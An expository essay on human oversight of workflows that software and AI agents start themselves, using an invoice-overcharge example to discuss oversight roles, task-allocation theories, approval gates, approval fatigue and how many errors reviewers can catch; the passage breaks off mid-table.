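# Human oversight roles in automated workflows where machines start the work

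## What changes when a machine starts the work

Human oversight of automated work is how people check, correct, stop and answer for what software does. A workflow is the series of steps by which people or software take a task from start to result. In the familiar case, a person starts the workflow. An accountant opens a file or a doctor orders a test, and software helps from there. In many workplaces, software now starts the workflow. It detects something, opens a task, and then either does the task or sends it to a person to do or approve.

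Machines have long been able to start work. A thermostat turns on a boiler, and a smoke alarm starts an evacuation. AI agents are newer. These are language-model systems that choose their own steps and use tools to act, as well as answer in text. They can start office work that used to begin only when somebody thought of it.

### Five functions in every task

Someone or something has to start a task, assign it, do it, judge it and answer for it. Starting a task, or initiation, means deciding that something should be done, and done now. Assigning it means choosing who or what will do it. Judging it means accepting, rejecting or changing the work, and answering for it means explaining the work afterwards and bearing the consequences.

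At a large company that pays many suppliers, a clerk might read an invoice, remember that the agreed price was lower, phone the supplier, write a demand for repayment and take it to a manager. Suppose the company then installs payment software that scans the invoices and opens 400 cases of suspected overcharging a day. For each case, the software drafts a demand for repayment, assigns a clerk to phone the supplier and requests a manager's approval.

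| Function | A clerk starts the work | Software starts the work |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | The clerk spots an odd price and decides to look into it | The software flags the invoice and opens a case |
| Assigning | The clerk keeps the case or asks a colleague to take it | The software puts the case in a clerk's queue |
| Doing | The clerk phones the supplier and writes the demand | The software writes the demand and the clerk makes the call |
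| Judging | The manager decides, and can ask the clerk why the case exists | The manager approves or rejects the software's draft |
| Answering for it | The clerk and the manager | The manager or the company, though neither picked the case |

The software now starts and assigns the work, and people and software share in carrying it out. The manager's job looks the same on an organisation chart, but the manager used to judge a colleague's suspicion and now judges a case the software has flagged. Responsibility has hardly changed, because people still answer for the demand, although no person decided that this supplier should receive one.

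*Human-AI Collaboration* (Weiss, 2026) usefully distinguishes initiative from autonomy. It defines autonomy as how independently an AI system operates, which is determined by the scope of the task it receives, and initiative as whether the system waits for human input or acts on its own. The invoice software has a good deal of initiative but little autonomy, since it opens every case but can send nothing without the manager. A coding agent that a programmer sets to work for a whole day has little initiative but a good deal of autonomy. The older levels of automation scales grade how much of a task the machine takes over, but don't address who decided that the task should exist.

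Weiss focuses on the "centaur" arrangement, in which the human is in control, and leaves aside the "reverse centaur", in which the AI drives the interaction. A clerk who phones suppliers from a list that software compiled is much closer to the reverse centaur.

### Four kinds of trigger

A trigger sets off a machine-started task. The simplest is a set time, as when a sales report goes out every Monday at eight. A trigger can also be an event, such as smoke setting off an alarm that calls the fire brigade. With a threshold, software acts when a number it computes passes a limit. A bank's system, for example, holds a card payment if its fraud score is too high. The last kind of trigger is a model's own judgement that something needs doing. For example, an agent reads the day's customer emails, finds several complaints that seem to describe the same fault, and opens a repair ticket without being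 asked.

These triggers differ in how much a person decided beforehand. Someone who schedules a Monday report knows what will happen and when, while the owner of a smoke alarm knows only what will happen. A threshold adds a number that someone chose, and changing that number changes how many tasks are started. The invoice software best fits this type. When a model uses its own judgement, nobody has written down the condition for starting work. People may have given the agent a goal and some limits, but they learn what it treats as a reason to act by watching what it does.

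The boundaries between these kinds are rough. A smoke detector, for example, has a density setting inside it. Real systems also chain the kinds together. The AI company Anthropic gives an example in its documentation for scheduled tasks in Claude Code, its coding agent. A monitoring tool calls the agent when errors pass a threshold, and the agent examines the error, compares it with recent changes to the code and opens a draft fix. The engineer on call then reviews that draft "instead of starting from a blank terminal".

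### Agent products that run on schedules and events

Commercial AI agents gained these triggers within about two years. In January 2025 OpenAI introduced Tasks, which let subscribers schedule ChatGPT to act at set times, for example to summarize financial news at market close (Fortune, 2025). Later that year Isa Fulford, of the team behind ChatGPT agent, said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet* that users still initiated every agent task, but that agents should in future act without being asked.

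On August 25, 2026, ChatGPT gained event triggers, which let a new Gmail message, a Slack message or activity on a GitHub pull request (a proposed change to shared code) start a task, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* lists current limits of 30 runs an hour and 720 a day for one user's event-triggered tasks, which is more than the number of cases the invoice software opens.

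Claude Code can similarly start work on a schedule, when another program calls it, or in response to an event on GitHub, though the feature is still a research preview. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code*, which uses the feature's earlier name, gives the example of an agent that takes the top bug from a tracker at 2 a.m. each day, attempts a fix and opens a draft for review. *VS Code Agents Can Now Work While You're Away*, a post on a developer blog, describes how agents in the code editor VS Code can also check a repository every morning without the user starting a session.

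All of these wait for a time or event that a user has specified. OpenAI's dots, launched on September 29, 2026, look for work themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes them as "always-on agents". *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, also from OpenAI, gives a household version of the invoice example. A dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Dots' unprompted research is read-only, according to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*.

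In *Dots opens up*, the reporter Ortiz (2026) describes setting up a dot, giving it no further input, and soon receiving notifications about things it had flagged. Ortiz had been sceptical of agents and was amazed by the results.

OpenAI also made dots available by default to eligible enterprise customers from November 18, 2026, though administrators can opt out, according to its *Getting started with your dot*. *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, lists specialist versions for accounting, marketing and legal work. Shipper's *Vibe Check* (2026) names OpenClaw, Grok Bots and Muse as products of the same type.

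An "always-on" agent spends most of its time asleep, according to Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), so the term describes the user's experience more than the machinery. When an event arrives in an inbox, a background program picks it up, the agent does its work and saves a record of what happened, and then it goes back to sleep. Anthropic also notes that most AI agents still run only when a user sends a message. Machine-started work is therefore the newer and smaller part of what agents do. The makers' descriptions show what the products allow, which may differ greatly from how people use them.

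### Executor, judge, monitor, accountable owner

When a machine starts the work, the people around it take on one or more of four roles. An executor, such as the clerk who phones the supplier, carries out a task that a machine has created or assigned. A judge, such as the manager, accepts, rejects or changes what a machine proposes or has done.

The manager works at an approval gate, where the workflow stops until a person approves. Engineers use various names for these gates in agent systems. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, describe human-in-the-loop checkpoints, where execution pauses for permission, clarification or other input. A scheduled task in ChatGPT may also need approval to send a message or change outside data, in which case it waits for the user.

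A monitor watches a running process and may step in, but nobody consults the monitor about each step. The invoice company has no monitor yet. It would have one if it let the demands go out without approval and had a supervisor watch the day's traffic on a screen. The activity view that OpenAI added to its app in December 2026 makes users monitors, since it lets them watch, stop or redirect what their dots are doing in the background, as Ortiz reports.

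Judges are "in the loop" and monitors are "on the loop". In practice, the work stops if a judge does nothing but goes ahead if a monitor does nothing.

Neither phrase conveys much about how well the person understands the work. *The Control Room for Agentic AI*, from the Swedish research institute RISE, argues that the human's grasp of what the agents are doing is becoming the scarce resource. Sverker Janson, who directs RISE's centre for applied AI, had seven agent terminals open when he was interviewed. His colleague Laurynas Adomaitis called that a very poor interface because it does not show how far each agent has got or how the agents relate to one another. Janson had presumably started those agents himself and so knew what each was for, whereas someone monitoring machine-started work lacks even that knowledge.

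The accountable owner is the named person or body that must explain a machine-started action and bear its consequences. Software can attach a name to an action without anyone having considered who should be accountable. In Claude Code, a scheduled task belongs to one user's account, and Anthropic states that whatever the task does through that user's connected services "appears as you". Code changes and Slack messages carry the user's name, even if the user was asleep when the task ran. In the invoice company, the owner could be the manager who approved the demand, the executive who bought the software, or the company itself. Legal duties narrow the choice in some fields, but in others no one decides until something goes wrong.

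### What goes missing with initiation

A person who starts a task knows why it exists. A clerk who notices an odd price remembers the price the buyer negotiated, so if the supplier says the price rose in March, the clerk can tell whether that settles the matter. A clerk who takes the same case from a queue has only the words "suspected overcharge" and whatever explanation the software attached. That clerk will find it harder to argue with the supplier and to know when to drop the case.

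OpenAI's help page has a small example of the same gap. One of its frequently asked questions is "Why did I receive a Weekly finances update I did not create?" According to the page, connecting a bank account to ChatGPT may create the task. The update is harmless and easy to delete, but people would not need to ask this about a task they had started themselves.

People also lose control over when work starts. In the older arrangement, the clerk raised a case when they had the contract at hand and an hour free. The software raises cases whenever its scan finishes. The manager can let them wait but can't control how many arrive or how fast, and a long run of requests that are nearly all harmless wears down attention, an effect known as approval fatigue. Machine timing also has advantages. An agent can check for errors right after each software release, when the check is needed, even at three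 in the morning.

The most serious loss is that the manager never sees the overcharges the software misses. The 400 suspected overcharges the manager sees each day can show how often the software raises a false alarm, but they give no information about the ones it missed.

An automated workflow can miss cases for mundane reasons while the reviewer's queue still looks normal. When GitHub events exceed an hourly cap, Claude Code drops the surplus until the hour resets. A pattern filter for "hotfix" in the titles of code changes matches only titles that consist of exactly that word, unless the pattern allows for text on either side. Anthropic warns developers that a crash can lose an event if outside programs call an agent directly, and it recommends a stored inbox for that reason.

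Clerks may well miss more overcharges than the software does, since no clerk reads every invoice. But when clerks did the checking, everyone knew that most invoices had gone unexamined. Once software scans them all, an invoice without a case looks as if it passed. Weiss recommends that people who delegate work to AI review at least a sample of its outputs. For the invoice software, that sample would also have to include invoices for which it opened no case.

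Whoever switched the software on did, in a sense, start the work, which is a good reason to look for the accountable owner among those who set the trigger. But that person approved a type of case without seeing any particular one. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its design for scheduled tasks. When a trigger fires, the agent treats the stored instructions as its assignment, but they cannot count as the user's approval or consent for actions during the run. With dots, the user's original decision is even further removed from any particular case, because the agent works out the tasks. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes the user as supplying goals and defining what the agent may do alone.

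Evidence on how people cope in these roles comes from very different kinds of sources. Theories propose how to divide the functions, and mathematical models estimate how much one person can check, given assumed speeds and error rates. In experiments, researchers plant known mistakes and count how many a reviewer stops, though the participants are often not doing their own jobs. Field studies follow people doing their own jobs, usually without a reliable record of what the right decision would have been. Usage records from software companies can cover enormous numbers of approvals but contain almost no information about the reasons for them. Interviews and surveys provide reasons, but respondents may misjudge their own vigilance. Case reports describe failures in detail and seldom mention problems that reviewers caught. Legal sources establish who is accountable for an action, even if that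 person could not have stopped it. Design tests compare ways of stepping in, often on a prototype and over a short period.

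## Theories of who should do what

Theories of task allocation offer ways to decide what people and machines should each do. A company that installs invoice software, for example, has to decide whether the software may send a demand by itself, whether a manager should see every case, and whether clerks should still read invoices. Many of these theories come from work on aircraft and undersea robots, where the task was already under way and nobody needed to ask who had started it.

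### Fitts's list

In 1951 ten psychologists advised the US Air Navigation Development Board on how to divide the work of future air traffic control between people and machines. Their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), listed the relative strengths of each in two columns, which engineers now call the Fitts list.

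| People surpassed the machines of 1951 at | Machines surpassed people at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
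| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Judgment | |

Read literally, the list implies that each function should go to humans or machines, depending on which does it better. At the invoice company, software would compare prices because the work is repetitive, a clerk would phone the supplier because that requires improvising, and the manager would make the judgments.

Fitts and colleagues warned that they could not foresee what machines people would later build. Language models can now do much of what their list says people do better than machines, so anyone using the list to divide work today would first have to revise it, and probably revise it again a year later.

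Other advice in the same chapter has aged better. Fitts and colleagues thought that people make poor monitors, because long inactivity leaves them bored and inattentive, and because nobody can take over sensibly in an emergency without knowing what was happening just before it. They suggested that machines should generally monitor people, the reverse of the usual arrangement. They also wanted human tasks to be active and interesting, and the best-informed person to make the decisions. The invoice company breaks that last principle, because the manager who decides may have read neither the invoice nor the contract.

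The main objection to the list is that it compares humans and machines separately, while the designer has to make them work together. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"), Dekker and Woods (2002) argue that automation transforms how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. For example, if software scans invoices for overcharges and a clerk still makes the phone calls about them, after a year the clerk may no longer know what an odd price looks like. Dekker and Woods would replace the question of who does what with "How do we make them get along together?"

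In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argue that automated systems should be designed so that people can see what the machine is doing and what it will do next, and can redirect it easily. A manager overseeing invoice software, for example, would need to see which contract the software had used and be able to tell it to leave a supplier alone until a renegotiation is over, and an approve button allows neither.

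The list does have defenders. In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, de Winter and Dodou (2011) survey sixty years of criticism and point out that even one of the list's strongest early critics accepted the individual facts in it. They treat the list as a scientific theory that explains which functions people automate, and they think it captures the most important regularity, that functions go to machines when machines perform them better. This is a fair defence, but it greatly narrows the list's purpose. On their reading, the list explains allocations that people have already made rather than guiding an engineer through a new one.

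### Ten levels and four stages

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied the remote control of undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms. They replaced the choice between person and machine with a scale of ten levels of automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated the scale in the form that most engineers know.

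| Level | What the computer does | What has to happen before the action goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The person chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The person chooses and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The person takes it up or does something else |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The person must consent |
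| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The person must merely fail to object |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Nothing |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Nothing |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Nothing |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | Nothing |

Level 5 is an approval gate and level 6 is a veto window. If the invoice manager goes home ill with fifty cases unread, the demands to suppliers wait at level 5 but go out at level 6. This single step on the scale reverses the effect of a person's absence or inattention, whereas the step from 2 to 3 hardly matters. From level 7 upwards people can only repair what the machine has done, and at levels 8 and 9 an accountable owner may not find out that a repair is needed.

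A single number also can't show how automation varies between the stages of a task. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divided a task into gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting, and gave each stage its own level. The invoice software reads every invoice and works out which look wrong without consulting anyone, so it is near the top of the scale for gathering and analysis. It is at level 5 for deciding. Acting is partly automated, since the software writes the letter and a clerk makes the call.

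The profile shows a weakness that the single scale hides. Managers at two companies might each approve every demand. One sees the invoice beside the contract, while the other sees only the words "suspected overcharge" and a draft letter. Both work at level 5, but the second approves a conclusion without the material to check it. Parasuraman and colleagues would choose among such profiles mainly by their effects on people: mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. They treat the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors as secondary criteria.

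### Autonomy and initiative

Neither model has much to do with who starts the task. Suppose a clerk grows suspicious of an invoice, asks the software to draft a demand and approves the draft. Now suppose the software flags the invoice, opens the case and drafts the demand, and a manager approves it. Both workflows are level 5, and their four-stage profiles can also be identical from the moment the case exists.

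Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale lets the computer decide whether a job should be done only at level 10, the highest, where people have already lost every other form of control. The scale therefore has no level for the invoice software, which decides that a case should exist and then waits for a manager's approval.

Weiss treats autonomy and initiative as separate dimensions, which allows for workflows that machines start and humans oversee. Combining the two dimensions gives four scenarios, and the invoice company could run all four side by side.

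| Scenario | Autonomy | Initiative | In the invoice company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Low | Low | A clerk pastes one invoice into a chatbot and asks whether the price looks right |
| Delegation | High | Low | The manager orders a review of last year's invoices, and the software carries it through to sent demands |
| Assistance | Low | High | The software opens 400 cases a day and sends nothing without approval |
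| Co-creation | High | High | The software opens cases, sends demands and chooses which suppliers to pursue further |

The company as described so far belongs in the Assistance row. Weiss's example is a set of agents inside a text editor that comment on the claims in a writer's latest changes. In this scenario, the machine may improve one part at the expense of the whole, so Weiss advises people to review its output against the goal of the whole task. The manager would ask whether the company wants to send this supplier a demand in the week it is negotiating next year's prices.

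The fit is worse in the last row. Weiss has in mind a partner whose perspective the human invites, such as an agent that proposes themes in interview data for a researcher to revise. Software that sends demands overnight is high on both axes, but it is not a partner in this sense. Weiss also assumes that the user is expert enough to judge the output, which may not be true of a clerk working through a queue.

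Still, the two axes are useful in practice because they call for different controls. An approval gate limits autonomy but does not reduce the 400 cases, so a better approval screen would not reduce the number of requests for a manager who complains of too many. To limit initiative, the company has to change the trigger, for example by flagging only differences above a certain sum or capping the number of cases a day.

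How much initiative a system has depends partly on the definition. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) reserves the word "proactive" for systems that weigh what they observe against standing commitments, and counts a system that responds to a schedule or an event as reactive. By that standard the invoice software is reactive, because someone set its threshold in advance. The distinction matters little to the manager, who receives cases without asking for them either way. It matters more to whoever must answer for the software, because a fixed threshold at least gives them a written condition to point to.

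Ferreira calls the question of whether anything should be done now, and in what mode, the "activation problem". The modes include asking, monitoring, deferring and deliberately refraining. In Ferreira's example, a personal agent receives a critical warning from work, a burst of family messages about a school event and an alert that its user has not moved for hours. The work warning should come first, unless the messages report that a child is on the way to hospital. An agent that raises all three at once serves its user badly, even though it has perceived everything correctly.

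### When to act, ask or do nothing

In 1999, Horvitz worked out a rule for a simpler version of this problem. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a Microsoft research program that examined each email its user opened and estimated the chance that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment. Its first training set was about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar.

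Let p be the chance that the action is right. In LookOut this meant the chance that the user had the goal of scheduling; in the invoice company it would be the chance that the demand is justified. There are four possible outcomes, since the action can be right or wrong and the machine can take it or not. Horvitz gives each outcome a value and weights it by its probability:

- value of acting = p × (value of a right act) + (1 − p) × (value of a wrong act)
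- value of not acting = p × (value of a missed act) + (1 − p) × (value of rightly leaving things alone)

Each of these is a straight line when plotted against p. The machine should choose the option whose line is higher, and the threshold for action is the value of p where the lines cross.

Let p be the probability that acting is right, W the loss from a wrong act compared with doing nothing, and M the loss from a missed act compared with acting. Acting then loses (1 − p) × W on average, and doing nothing loses p × M. The two are equal when p = W / (W + M). If a wrong demand loses 90 because it offends a good supplier, and a missed overcharge loses 10, the threshold is 90/100. The software should act if p is above 90 percent and otherwise drop the case.

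Now let the software ask. Suppose a question costs 3 in interruption and the person always answers correctly, so that the right thing happens afterwards and the interruption is the only loss. The three options then have these average costs:

- do nothing: 10p
- ask: 3
- act: 90(1 − p)

The software should do nothing when p is below 0.30, because the expected loss from doing nothing, 10p, is then less than the loss of 3 from asking. It should act when p is above 1 − 3/90, or about 0.967, because the expected loss from acting, 90(1 − p), is then less than 3. Between 0.30 and 0.967, it should ask.

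| p | Do nothing | Ask | Act | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2 | 3 | 72 | Do nothing |
| 0.60 | 6 | 3 | 36 | Ask |
| 0.90 | 9 | 3 | 9 | Ask |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 3 | 4.5 | Ask |
| 0.98 | 9.8 | 3 | 1.8 | Act |

Software that is 95 percent sure should still ask before acting, because a wrong action causes nine times the loss of a missed one. Asking helps most when the software is 90 percent sure, where it reduces the expected loss by 6. If asking itself caused a loss of more than 9, the software should never ask.

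Horvitz expected the harm from a wrong decision to vary with circumstances. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is deep in another task, which raises the threshold for acting, while failing to take a wanted action does more harm when the user is in a hurry, which lowers it. The machine also has more than three options, because it can do part of a task. Horvitz's principle was that a machine should do less when it is uncertain, but do it correctly. When LookOut could not find a date in a message, for example, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user.

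The rule treats each question separately, so it assigns the 400th request of the day the same penalty of 3 as the first. Approval fatigue makes it unlikely that the two are equally burdensome. The rule also assumes that p measures what it appears to measure. Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026), in *Position*, object that a system can express uncertainty only about things it already represents. Suppose a buyer agreed to a higher price by phone and nobody updated the contract file. The software has no variable for the phone call, so it compares the invoice with the file, correctly calculates a confidence of 98 percent from that information, and under the rule sends the demand without asking.

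Software also needs permission to send a demand, however high p is. Horvitz's software serves the person using it, and the worst it can do is put a wrong entry on the screen for that person to delete. But a demand goes to an outsider in the company's name. Ferreira adds a "mandate" to the calculation, meaning an authorization to act on somebody's behalf which that person can revoke. Software with no mandate to send demands should not send them.

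### Handing over authority along with the task

Agents also pass work to other agents and to people, and a task can change hands several times before anyone does it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind researchers, starts from the observation that whoever delegates a task not only splits it up but also transfers authority to act and responsibility for the result, and has to make the purpose and limits clear.

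One theory describes tasks by eleven attributes. Seven are common in project plans: complexity, criticality, uncertainty, duration, cost, resource requirements and constraints. The other four are verifiability (how easily someone can check the result), reversibility (whether anyone can undo the effects), contextuality (how much background information, possibly sensitive, the task requires) and subjectivity (how much success depends on preference).

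Whether a person or a machine should do a task depends mostly on whether its effects can be reversed and its results checked. Tomašev and colleagues class drafting an email as reversible and sending one to an outsider as irreversible, which supports the invoice company's choice to put the approval gate between drafting an email to a supplier and sending it. When a result is hard to check, they would divide the task until each piece has an outcome that someone can verify. "Recover overcharges" could be split into comparing the invoice with the contract, which software can check, and deciding whether to press a supplier the company depends on. That decision goes to a person because dividing it further would not make it a question of fact.

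An agent's authority should vary with the stakes. For routine, reversible work, it can hold standing permissions. In high-stakes settings, it would receive access only for the length of the task, in some cases after a person approves. An agent that delegates part of a task may pass on only the permissions that part requires. If its behaviour starts to look suspicious, its permissions lapse, along with any passed down from it to other agents.

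An agent that delegates work remains responsible for it. If agent A delegates to B and B to C, B must check C's work and answer to A for it. Users cannot be expected to audit the last agent in a long chain, so Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask its human principal for new authority.

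This device is neat, but it has two gaps. First, an agent has no money of its own, so its "full liability" has to rest on a deposit, an insurer or the company that runs it. The framework suggests deposits and insurance but does not settle who pays for them. Second, in the framework, a chain of accountability begins with a human who specifies a task or an intent. When an agent's own judgement triggers the work, the human at the top may have supplied only a general goal, leaving no original instruction to compare the result with.

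Tomašev and colleagues take machines delegating to people as seriously as people delegating to machines. They cite research in which delegation by machines improved joint performance, but they criticize current practice. In ride-hailing and logistics, software already allocates and sequences tasks and sets performance targets, and they cite a growing literature that links this to stress, health risks and worse jobs.

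One set of proposals would give some standing to the executor, the person who carries out the task a machine assigns. Under these proposals, the agreement should protect the person as much as the machine, with compensation if the machine cancels the task and a right to renegotiate when circumstances change. The machine should avoid micromanaging, have some information about the people it assigns work to and their relationships with one another, and accept valid overrides. Sometimes it should assign a task to a group or go through a qualified human intermediary, so that colleagues keep dealing with each other.

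The framework also suggests that the machine should occasionally assign people work it could do itself, to maintain their skills, and should give junior staff tasks at the edge of their ability. At the invoice company, a clerk might receive a batch of unflagged invoices each week and look for overcharges unaided. This might also catch overcharges that the software missed and so never put in the approval queue, a benefit the framework does not mention.

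The framework from Tomašev and colleagues is a theoretical proposal with no reported experiments, and some of its advice omits necessary numbers. They want software to let low-risk work through and, when uncertainty is high, to slow the reviewer down, for example by requiring a written justification. They also warn of approval fatigue but do not say how many requests are too many.

### Where theory runs out

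Horvitz's rule comes closest to settling an allocation without evidence about people, because it gives exact thresholds, but those thresholds depend on how much it costs to ask a person a question. Take an invoice with p = 0.60. If a question costs 3, the software should ask, because dropping the case would cost 6. If the manager has to dig out the contract before answering, and the question really costs 8, asking is the best choice only when p is between 0.80 and about 0.91, so the software should drop the same invoice. Finding out which answer is right requires timing managers at work.

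The decision is just as sensitive to the other input, the probability p that a demand is justified. If the software assigns p = 0.98 to a batch of cases in which only 90 percent of the demands are justified, it will act on all of them at an average loss of 9 per case, compared with 3 for asking. Horvitz seems to have understood this dependence on measurement. LookOut's designers recorded how long several users spent on a message before turning to the calendar, found that the delay grew with the length of the message, and used the result to time the program's offers. Users could also set their own thresholds for asking and acting.

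The scales also need data to support them. An intermediate level of automation is supposed to keep operators involved and so avoid the poor performance of people who are out of the loop. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes an attempt to examine this prediction about behaviour with a control task at various levels of automation. Replying to a fellow researcher's comments on such work, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that the existing models may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that the gap between prediction and observation is frustrating.

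The first research objective in the report by Fitts and colleagues was to find out how well people and machines each perform the critical functions. They presented even their firmest view, that people cannot efficiently monitor automatic equipment, as a hypothesis to be tested in power plants and at military lookout posts.

Theory can still rule out some arrangements. With the costs above, software should never interrupt anyone if a question costs more than 9, whatever p is. An approval gate will not reduce the number of cases that a badly set trigger produces, and a supervisor who cannot see or redirect what the software is doing is a monitor in name only. To choose among the rest, a company needs to know how its own people perform. The worked example assumed a manager who always answers correctly, which no manager with 400 cases a day will do.

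## Models of how much a person can check

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a process can make the work left to people harder. The paper deals mainly with industrial plants and aircraft, where designers automate normal running and expect a person to take over when something goes wrong.

The argument starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable. The designer automates as much as possible and leaves operators the tasks that were too hard to automate, which are usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

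Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. After a long spell of only watching, an operator who used to bring the plant smoothly to a new setting may overshoot and make it swing back and forth, as a beginner would. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people learn it by acting and seeing the results. Yet operators have to take over just when the plant is behaving oddly and they need more skill than usual. The first people to supervise an automated plant can draw on years of manual work that their successors won't have done.

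Operators also need to know what has just been happening, as Fitts and colleagues pointed out. In manually run plants, some operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Alarms can replace continuous watching, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

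The last premise is that a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. The operator can't follow them in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". The whole argument implies that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

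Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply the argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). They add that the user has to pursue a goal and supervise the agent at the same time, while the agent produces intermediate steps faster than anyone can properly review them. People who learn a task with an agent's help may never acquire the skill that Bainbridge's operators lost.

### Where the argument could fail

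Several of these premises apply less well to office work. Bainbridge concludes that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure, and an invoice can usually wait until the next day. Frequent alarms also give operators practice, so a manager who handles 400 cases a day gets plenty of practice at judging flagged invoices, but could lose the skill of spotting an odd price that nobody has flagged.

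The half-hour limit may not apply to reading invoices either, because it comes from experiments with brief signals that people miss if they look away. Reading invoices is more like screening medical images, where, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, people examine each image for as long as they choose.

Checking is not always as hard as deciding. A manager with the contract at hand can confirm one price in a minute or two, but could never compare every invoice with every contract. The manager may also know about a phone call that the software has no record of. Checking is hardest when the reviewer has the same information as the machine and less time to use it.

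Bainbridge's evidence on automated help is mixed. In one set of experiments, people controlled a single process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. In another study, computer advice made results worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer. The ironies are therefore good reasons to expect trouble, but a company can't use them to predict how many errors its manager will miss.

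### Four hundred cases and one manager

Suppose a manager needs two minutes to compare an invoice with its contract and read the draft demand. Checking 400 cases would then take 13.3 hours. A manager with six hours a day for this work could spend 54 seconds on each case. The company would need three managers to give each case two minutes.

Suppose also that 2 percent of the demands, or 8 a day, are wrong. The number of wrong demands that reach suppliers depends on the manager's catch rate, which is the share of them the manager stops. The three rates below are assumptions.

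| Catch rate | Wrong demands stopped per day | Wrong demands sent per day | Sent in a year of 250 working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.2 | 0.8 | 200 |
| 50% | 4 | 4 | 1,000 |
| 14% | 1.1 | 6.9 | 1,720 |

In all three rows, the company's records would show that a manager reviewed every demand. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "oversight saturation" when agents produce more than their overseers can examine, and warns that this can happen unnoticed long before anything visibly fails.

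The manager could instead read 180 cases carefully and approve the other 220 unread. If the wrong demands are spread evenly across the cases and careful reading catches 90 percent of those it covers, the manager catches about 40 percent of all wrong demands (180/400 × 90 percent). Checking all 400 cases at 54 seconds each is better only if it catches more than 40 percent.

Careful reading becomes more attractive if the software can pick out the cases most likely to be wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work but 29.6 percent of the other's. With 400 cases a day, they would have to review 157 cases for the first system and 118 for the second, a difference of over an hour a day at two minutes per case. A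 company that chose software on accuracy alone would miss this difference.

How many errors a workflow catches also depends on whether people check cases the software didn't flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates errors in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. In its baseline, AI flags 80 percent of the errors it could detect, and reviewers correct 80 percent of the real errors among those flags, so together they fix 64 percent of detectable errors. Lowering either rate to 60 percent reduces that total to 48 percent. In both cases, 17 jurisdictions reach the error target if people review only what the AI flags, and 24 or 25 reach it if ordinary reviews of unflagged cases also continue. These results come from a model with assumed rates, but they support keeping some clerks on invoices that the software passed.

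### Why rare errors are harder to spot

A person's catch rate varies with how common targets are, and people miss a larger share when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did.

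Signal detection theory offers two possible reasons why people miss more targets when targets are rare. People may become worse at telling targets from everything else, or they may demand more evidence before they report one. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found strong support for the second explanation and no reliable change in people's ability to distinguish targets. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners showed much the same shift as novices. Small studies reported the largest shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

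To calculate the effect of a higher threshold, suppose the manager feels some doubt about each demand and rejects every demand for which that doubt exceeds the threshold. Doubt follows a bell curve for both sound and wrong demands, but its average is two standard deviations higher for wrong ones.

| Where the manager sets the threshold | Wrong demands caught, of 8 | Sound demands rejected, of 392 |
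|---|---|---|
| Halfway between the two averages | 6.7 | 62 |
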